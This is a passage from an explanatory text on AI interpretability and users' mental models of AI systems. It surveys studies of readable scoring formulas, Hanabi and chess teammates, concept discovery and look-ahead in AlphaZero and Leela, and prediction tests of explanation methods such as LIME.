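| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
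|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, which gives a risk of 50%. At 30, the same person would score 0, for a risk of 26.9%. Anyone with the card can work out how a different age would change the output without a separate explanation.

A judge can also see what the card leaves out. It has no entry for the seriousness of the current crime, so she knows that she has to consider that herself. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it.

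### Lipton's three senses of transparency

The scoring card is easy to follow for several reasons, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates into three senses of transparency. Simulatability means a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means each input, number and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a single best solution.

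| Sense | Three-rule list | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, in seconds | No, it examines about 60,000 positions a second |
| Decomposability | Yes | Only for the inputs, the search rule and the outputs |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes, CORELS finds the best list by its own measure | No, nobody can predict what training will produce |

A system can be transparent in one sense but not in another. Physics-based hurricane models use equations that meteorologists understand, but no forecaster could do the calculations by hand.

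Lipton warns against assuming that any type of system is inherently transparent. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions about each case can have more than a million endpoints (2²⁰). A person can follow one case through it but cannot grasp the whole tree, and a small neural network might be easier to understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable methods, therefore limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simple enough for a person to simulate.

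A formula's weights can mislead even when they are easy to read. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a formula for predicting flu can change from positive to negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age. He also describes a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, but using the system to decide who needed treatment would have endangered them. A doctor could spot this error in a short list of weights if she knew enough to question it.

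### Do people notice the mistakes of a clear formula?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a system better when they can read it. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a formula. In the first experiment, the formula used either two features of the apartment or all eight, and participants saw either its internal numbers or only its output. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so the researchers could isolate the effect of how they presented the formula. The simpler version was

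price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Participants first practised on ten apartments. For each of 12 more, they guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Of the 998 people who worked with a formula, the 248 who saw the two-feature version in full predicted the formula's output significantly better than the others did (p < 0.001). But people who saw all eight numbers in the longer version predicted the output worse than the other groups, including those who saw no numbers. A formula that is simple for a statistician can apparently still be too long for users.

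Being able to predict the formula did not help people decide when to follow it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear two-feature formula followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature one (p = 0.5). On average, everyone would have done better by accepting their formula's predictions.

The last apartment tested whether people would notice a large mistake. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula gave

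3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

With one bathroom, the same apartment would have had a predicted price of $816,000. Anyone who could see the formula could work out that two extra bathrooms had added $700,000 to the predicted price of a one-bedroom apartment. Yet people who saw the formula corrected this prediction less than people who did not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

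The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that the apartment was unusual. Among participants who did not get the message, those who saw the formula again corrected its prices less than those who did not see it. Both groups made larger corrections when they got the message, and the difference between them was no longer significant. The third experiment also found no difference, perhaps because people had estimated every price themselves before they saw the formula, which may have led them to look more closely at each apartment.

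The participants were members of the public using one formula, and a property dealer might have noticed the extra bathrooms. Being able to read the formula helped the researchers design the misleading apartments, because they could see from its weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A developer can likewise inspect a readable system to find part of its error boundary and warn users about it.

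### Partners in Hanabi

A user who works alongside a system has to anticipate its next action, often without time to study a formula. Researchers have studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. A player who learns that one of her cards is red also has to work out why her partner gave that hint.

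Programs that learn through self-play can develop private codes. Two copies of the same program could use a hint about red to mean "discard your oldest card", which would work as long as both used the code. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that when learned agents from different training runs played together, they scored only slightly above zero.

Developers can train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In the card game Hanabi, people averaged 15.75 points with one such agent, according to *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), and about 15 with a hand-coded agent in an earlier study. Pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). These figures come from different groups of players, and *The Hanabi Challenge* warns that data from online games are biased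 because players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues directly compared learned and rule-based agents as teammates for people in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Each participant played one series of games with a learned agent and another with an agent that followed hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. There was no statistical difference in the scores, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that participants found it unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

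In this game, then, teams did not score measurably lower with the rule-based partner. But people may have liked it for its familiar conventions rather than its simplicity, because designers of rule-based Hanabi agents usually build in the conventions that human players already use. An equally simple agent with unfamiliar conventions might have been as unpopular as the learned one. A learned agent can also acquire conventions from a suitable partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), a study in which 94 people played with human, rule-based and learned partners, used a learned agent that had trained with a rule-based one derived from human play.

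In a larger experiment with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that measures of an agent's behaviour, such as how varied its actions were and how well it played with other AI agents, predicted which agents people preferred better than the team's final score did. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which partner produces the best results.

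### When a readable policy distracts

People may not benefit from studying how an AI partner works while they do a task with it, even if the partner is very simple. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments in Minecraft in which people worked with an agent that gathered materials and made parts for a house. Two small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes, controlled the agent. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's action.

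In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play that stopped every two minutes for questions. Each person saw some play without explanations, some with a short phrase about the agent's current decision, and some with the full trees. Both the phrase and the trees helped people understand the agent's decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next (p < 0.05).

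In the second, the researchers timed 30 people building the house with the agent. They classed 13 as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast each had built a house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower with both trees than with only the one that chose the agent's action.

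Paleja and colleagues suggest that the agent already behaved as experts expected, so reading about it only took up their time. The groups were small, and the researchers divided them after looking at the data, so the difference between novices and experts needs confirmation. Like the apartment experiments, this study kept the system the same and varied only what people saw of it. The study is evidence against making people read a policy while they work, but it cannot show whether participants would have done worse with a more complex agent.

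### Chess engines for weaker partners

A strong move can be a bad recommendation for someone who cannot follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) notes that chess players often try moves suggested by an engine and then do not know how to continue. The researchers built engines to avoid this problem and tested them in team chess. Each team had a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin flip before every move decided which engine played it. The weak engine was a version of Maia, a network that imitates human players, in this case those around the 20th percentile on a popular website.

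Suppose a strong engine and a weak partner play as a team, and a coin flip decides which of them plays the team's next move. The engine can now choose between two moves. After the first, the team has an 80% chance of winning if the engine plays next, but only 30% if the partner does. After the second, the chances are 65% and 60%. An engine that calculates as if it will always be in control chooses the first move, but the second is better because its average chance of winning is 62.5%, compared with 55% for the first.

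One of the new engines, the "expector", makes this kind of calculation over the next two moves, using models of the other players. The "tree" engine adds AlphaZero's search method to Maia. The third, the "attuned" engine, is Leela, the open-source version of AlphaZero, trained further on team games. All three beat teams led by Leela, although Leela was far stronger in ordinary chess. In the table, a draw counts as half a win.

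| Engine | Share of wins against Leela, ordinary chess |
|---|---|
| Expector | 14% |
| Attuned | 12.5% |
| Tree | 0.5% |

In team chess, the expector's share was about 66%. On average, its own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by 0.21 percentage points more than Leela's did, but its weak partner's moves lowered it by 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner. Part of this advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which is a different skill from helping one's own partner. Being weak was not enough to win, since a team led by Maia lost to Leela's.

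The result was similar in a variant called hand and brain, in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses the move. The tree engine did best, with about 60%. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often picks one that leads to a worse move but suits that partner better.

No people played in these experiments, and human partners may be less predictable than Maia. The new engines also contain, or rely on, neural networks that nobody can interpret. The results support the idea that the best partner need not be the strongest player, but a developer can apply that idea without making the system simple.

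### When no simple system is strong enough

The main objection to Rudin's advice is that some tasks have no simple system worth choosing. Nobody managed to write good enough rules for Go, and even Stockfish, whose evaluation function people could read, lost heavily to AlphaZero. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in image recognition, but replies that designers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy, for example by making them compare an image with past cases. These networks are "interpretable" in a broader sense, since a user who sees the comparison still cannot work out the network's next output by hand.

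A simpler system can be worth some loss of accuracy if users are better at catching its mistakes. Suppose that an opaque system is right 90% of the time and its users accept everything it produces. A simple alternative is right 85% of the time, and its users correct a fraction q of its errors without changing any correct outputs. They do better with the simple system if

85 + 15q > 90, or q > 1/3.

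If the simple system were right only 50% of the time, users would have to correct 80% of its errors to do as well. The apartment experiments suggest that people do not reach such a threshold just because they can read a formula, and that they may do better with a warning about unusual cases.

A weaker system that is easier to follow may greatly help someone who has to take over halfway through a task, but it offers little to someone who wants the best move in a position or the most accurate forecast of a storm's track. Limited time to learn is another reason to prefer a simpler teammate. Druce and colleagues found that users could not learn enough about their first StarCraft agent in about an hour.

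Rudin proposed that organisations introducing an opaque system should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. For predicting arrests, such a report would probably show that a short list of rules is as accurate as the opaque system, or nearly so. For Go or image recognition, it would show that readable alternatives are much less accurate, and users would still need another way to understand the opaque system.

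## The case for extracting the system's concepts and teaching them

Chess players may struggle to follow AlphaZero because they lack some of the ideas it has learned. If so, an explanation that uses only familiar terms, such as king safety, leaves out the part they most need. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and her colleagues therefore want people to learn new concepts from the system. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue that most attempts to interpret AI systems deal only with knowledge that machines and people share. They look instead for knowledge that only machines have. Their main example is move 37, which AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and Go players still discuss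 it.

Learning a concept well enough to apply it takes users more effort than reading a warning or a display, but it might make them better at the task and help them understand the system better. Most of the evidence so far is about task performance.

### Looking for human concepts with linear probes

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. Kim and her colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, which they call a concept vector. McGrath and colleagues looked for such directions in AlphaZero with linear probes. A linear probe is a formula that tries to calculate a concept from the activations z₁, z₂ and so on in one layer:

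g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b.

Suppose a layer had only two units, with activations z₁ and z₂, and 2z₁ − z₂ came close to Stockfish's king-safety score in thousands of positions. Simple arithmetic could then recover information about king safety from the layer, and (2, −1) would be the concept vector.

The researchers fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions, without changing the network. Their concepts included the parts of Stockfish's evaluation function and 116 concepts they programmed themselves. For each concept, they fitted a separate probe to every layer and to copies of the network saved at different stages of training. They also fitted probes to the raw input and to an untrained network. For many concepts, these comparison probes scored poorly, so when a probe did well on the trained network, training had made the information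 easier to recover.

For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Accuracy also rose through the first half of the network's 20 layers, then levelled off. One exception was whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, for which accuracy kept rising through the later layers. This suggests that those layers were still computing the consequences of possible moves.

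McGrath and colleagues then tested how well a few concepts could together predict the network's value for a position. Material and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after 8,000 steps, and their influence grew substantially from 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn.

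Kramnik, the former world champion on the team, had reached similar conclusions before he saw these results, by studying games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. In his view, the copy from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it evaluated material well, while the copy from 64,000 steps was better than the 32,000-step copy mainly at evaluating king safety.

A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. The probes could recover Stockfish's score for imbalance, which concerns unequal combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared layer. The score also had almost no influence on the predicted value.

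The later layers are harder to describe in human terms. McGrath and colleagues used another method to split the activations into recurring patterns, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. As AlphaZero became stronger, its later layers also became less useful for predicting Stockfish's scores for threats and material. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that these methods cannot detect.

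### Finding concepts that nobody has defined

To train a probe, researchers must first define the concept they are looking for. Schut and colleagues, who first described their work in the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one. These positions should therefore involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

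For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and took the line of play it preferred, along with a line it had rated lower. They recorded the network's activations after each move in both lines. They then looked for a vector v that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step t:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines. The score v · z multiplies each activation by the matching number in v and adds the results. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries makes v sparse, so most of its entries are zero. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so the following example also requires the preferred line to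 score at least 1 point more than the rejected line.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after one move | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rejected line, after one move | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preferred line, after two moves | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At both steps, unit 1 is 2 higher in the preferred line than in the rejected line, and unit 3 is 1 higher. A weight of 0.5 on unit 1 creates the gap, whereas unit 3 would need a weight of 1, so the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). This gives the preferred line scores of 1.5 and 2 and the rejected line scores of 0.5 and 1. The vector separates the two lines but does not show what unit 1 represents.

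Real layers are much larger (one that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations), so many vectors could separate a single pair of lines. To narrow the choice, the researchers also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off at later moves. They ignored pairs that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero might have chosen between those arbitrarily. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

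To decide which layers to search, the researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In layer 19, they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain patterns that human games lack, but the count does not show whether those patterns are useful.

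### Selecting concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could help another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on some positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on others.

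Students trained on examples of a concept improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. But they also improved more when tested on random positions, so they seem to have learned something about strong play in general as well as the particular concept.

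The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from k of the main directions in human games, u^h, and from the same number in AlphaZero's games, u^a. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ^h‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ^a‖².

If the human directions leave an error of 0.4 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty score is 0.1. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. The score is based on recorded games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could be counted as new.

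The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They chose such strong players because they thought the concepts would be just beyond what these players could find themselves. Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage.

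In the first phase, the grandmasters looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

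| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four did better after the teaching. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

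One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. Provoking a weakness this way is a familiar idea, but here the pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The sacrifice didn't win immediately, and without that pawn move it would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

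The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Yet Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles have in common. They linked the concept to the familiar ones of gaining space and recapturing material, but these links do not fully define it. The grandmaster may therefore have learned to recognise the idea without being able to explain it.

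### How strong is the evidence from the grandmasters?

The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the teaching in between, or who studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions instead. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice with the format. Schut and colleagues also mention that the examples may have prompted players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They think grandmasters would be less susceptible to this than weaker players, but they could not measure the effect.

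The tests on student networks included a comparison with random positions, and the students that studied a concept also got better at unrelated positions. If people learn in a similar way, the grandmasters could well have improved without learning the specific concepts. A control group that studied random AlphaZero lines would help show whether learning the concepts caused the improvement.

The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers assigned them to the first and third phases at random. This prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept, one easy puzzle changes a score by 25 percentage points.

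The statistical evidence also appears weaker than reported. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. A gain seven times its standard error would be very strong evidence. But if scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 correct answers, the standard error must be at least 0.32, and the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors. Even this assumes that the results for the 13 concepts are independent, although they came from only four people.

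Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. Others would struggle to repeat it exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the researchers did not release the individual answers. They did publish all the puzzles, so another team could give them to a control group.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Some facts about a network are easier to teach because people can put them into words, such as whether a chess network evaluates a position only as it stands or also accounts for future moves. McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero accounts for future moves. In the positions where one of their probes most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could always take Black's queen in an exchange, and the network seemed to be taking that capture into account.

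Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied look-ahead in the network of Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. They switched off the search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. The version they used is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. This let them test whether the activations for the square where a piece would land stored information about that future move.

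In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network calculates this line before it selects the sacrifice, its activations for h4 should affect which move it selects. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the sacrifice was no longer the best move. Then they copied the activations of one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how much lower the network rated the right move.

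They measured this preference in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the move. Changing the square of the third move, h4 in this puzzle, lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the squares of the first and third moves, changing even the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

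Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reached the first move. The transformer's attention heads pass information between squares, and one head often linked the third move's square to the first move's. When the researchers set the single number for this link to zero and left about 1.5 million others unchanged, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. A simple probe could also predict the best third move with 92% accuracy when Leela had found a single best line.

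These tests provide causal evidence, which McGrath and colleagues' probes did not, but the tests covered only positions where look-ahead was likely. From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Many of these involved sacrificing a piece that the opponent immediately captured, and the effects were weaker in the others. The researchers do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

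Later work suggests that the network's look-ahead is more extensive but a less reliable guide to its moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and that it considers several lines, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles that the network fails to solve and concluded that its learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead. A user who knows that Leela considers future moves therefore has a more accurate mental model, but still cannot tell whether look-ahead will determine its move in a particular position.

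### What Go players learned from moves alone

People can also learn from a system without studying its activations. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that average quality stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo beat leading players in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones.

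A second study, by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, examined nearly 750,000 moves. According to the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, professional players made better decisions when they used strategies that AI programs suggested.

These two studies followed many more people than the grandmaster study and recorded decisions in real games. But neither was a controlled experiment, and other changes in how professionals trained could have contributed to the improvement. Using a program as the judge may also exaggerate it, because players who copy moves that such programs recommend will score well even when they don't know why the moves are good. Shin and colleagues conclude only that superhuman AI "may have improved" human decisions.

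The Go results also raise the standard for concept extraction, because players seem to have improved by studying games and computer analysis without anyone first finding a concept vector. To justify the extra work, Schut and colleagues would need to show that people learn more from puzzles chosen with concept vectors than from the same time spent on ordinary AlphaZero games. Their student networks learned more from the chosen puzzles than from random positions, but nobody has yet made this comparison with people.

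Concept extraction might be most useful where people have little time to study or few examples to learn from. It may also extend beyond games, though Schut and colleagues tested it only on AlphaZero. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relates the method to work that finds concept vectors in other networks by comparing pairs of examples. It cites Collin Burns's argument that methods that do not need human labels should keep working when a system contains knowledge that people lack.

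### Learning chess from AlphaZero and predicting AlphaZero

A person can learn good moves from AlphaZero and still be unable to predict what it will do. The grandmasters' scores roughly measure prediction, because an answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Even after the teaching, they missed 27 of the 51 puzzles. The researchers had also chosen positions in which the concept applied. In an ordinary game, a player would first have to recognise that it applied and then judge whether AlphaZero would give it more weight than everything else on the board.

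The study also had players give the best move, which can differ from the move they expect AlphaZero to choose. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas people may exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time. A grandmaster could understand AlphaZero's idea perfectly but reasonably choose a simpler move, and the study would score that as a failure to learn.

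The results do not show where AlphaZero makes mistakes. Its move always counted as the correct answer, so a grandmaster who found a better one would have lost a point. Someone who needs to know when to overrule the system would have to study positions where it goes wrong. Go players had years of practice with superhuman programs, and their play seems to have improved, but they did not foresee the cyclic attack on KataGo.

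What people learn from one version of a system may not apply to another. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Many experts consider Black's two main replies to White's third move equally good.

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
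| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each network assigned these probabilities before any search. A player who had studied only the first run would expect the pawn move and be wrong about the second and third. This hardly matters to someone who wants to play the opening well, since both replies are good, but someone who has to anticipate the system's next move would have to study it again after retraining.

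Teaching could aim more directly at helping people predict what the system will do. Schut and colleagues suggest letting people try their own moves against AlphaZero, whose replies would show them why it rejects an alternative. Users of a language model could also ask it questions. To find out whether such teaching improves people's mental models, researchers would have to ask them to predict the system's moves in new positions, including some where the concept does not apply and some where the system makes a mistake.

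## Do explanations help people predict the system?

Researchers cannot observe a user's mental model directly, so they need a good way to measure whether an explanation, a warning or a display has improved it.

### How researchers measure mental models

Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods into four families. Researchers can ask questions, in interviews or on paper. They can have participants talk, either by thinking aloud as they use the system or by teaching someone else how it works. They can ask participants for structured judgements, such as rating their own comprehension or predicting the system's output. Or they can have participants make something, such as a drawing of where a voice assistant is and what surrounds it.

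Suppose a loan officer believes her lender's system refuses everyone who has missed a payment, when it actually approves such applicants if their income is high. She could state this belief in an interview and say where she got it. If she drew how the system works, the drawing might show that payment history affects the decision, but not how she thinks it weighs against income. She might rate her understanding six out of seven on a comprehension scale, because she does not know about the exception. A prediction test would expose her mistake if it included a high earner with a missed payment, but it would not reveal the belief behind her answer.

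*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (Villareale and Zhu, 2021) points out that most studies measure mental models after people have used a system, although the models change during use. Interviews and surveys interrupt the user, and thinking aloud captures only conscious thoughts. The paper suggests studying what people do in games. In Hey Robot, players try to make a smart speaker say a particular word without saying it themselves. In one session, players began with questions that made sense to them, then noticed that the speaker seemed to pick out keywords, and started wording their questions like web searches. Their questions showed roughly when their mental models changed. Such records still need interpretation, since a player might use keywords only because they worked last time.

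Thinking aloud may also change the behaviour that researchers want to observe. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was explained either with pictures of similar plates or with a list of ingredients. Of 11 people who thought aloud, eight preferred the pictures, but 63% of those who did the same task online without speaking preferred the list. The researchers suspect that talking made people study the explanations more closely. However, the people who thought aloud were mostly graduate students and the others were online workers, so the two groups may have had different preferences anyway.

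*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that measured people's mental models of AI systems. Some studies measured how well people understood a particular system, and others measured beliefs about a whole class of systems. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true of research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles.

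The review also found that studies went beyond the usual distinction between knowing how a system behaves and knowing how it works inside. In some, researchers assumed that people understand AI by analogy or as if it were a person. The Hey Robot players treated the speaker like a search engine, and the StarCraft players thought their agent was scared of big enemies. A prediction test can show whether such a belief leads to accurate predictions without revealing what the belief is. The review offers nine guidelines to help researchers choose their methods more deliberately.

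### Forward and counterfactual simulation tests

Prediction is the most direct of these measures for someone who has to work with a system. In a forward simulation test, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In a counterfactual simulation test, the person sees an input, the system's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input.

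Suppose a forward test uses a network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The method LIME explains an output by running the network on many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. A participant studies a married graduate for whom LIME gives a baseline of 0.20, plus 0.25 for being married and 0.20 for the degree. The total of 0.65 is above 0.5, so the network predicts a high income. The participant is then shown an unmarried graduate who is otherwise similar. She leaves out the 0.25, gets 0.40 and predicts that the network will output "low income". She may be wrong, because LIME calculated the weights for inputs close to the first person and they may not hold for the second.

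*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives an example of a counterfactual test. A network classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and participants had to predict its output for "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". According to LIME, the baseline and the words "funny" and "moment" added up to 1.04, and "sucks" took away 0.23, leaving 0.81. The new version kept the positive words, so even if "bothers" counted against the review as much as "sucks" had, the score would stay well above 0.5. A participant should therefore predict no change, which was correct. Three of six responses were right before the explanations, and five of six were right with explanations from LIME or from a method based on similar cases.

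A badly designed test can give away the answer. LIME displays the output it is explaining, so participants asked to predict that same output can read it off the screen. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same cases for the explanations and the test. People can also score well by working out the correct answer themselves and assuming that the system will agree, which works well when the system is usually right.

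### Which explanations improved predictions

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to prevent this. They used different cases for explanation and testing in the forward test, and chose cases so that the system was wrong on half of them. Participants predicted outputs after studying examples without explanations, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and about personal records from the income task.

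The experiment compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the same output for similar inputs. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that would change the output. Prototype is itself a neural network that classifies a case by its closest stored example and shows the user that example. A composite combined the other four.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell once people had the explanations. The left two columns and the right two columns divide the same responses in different ways.

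| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

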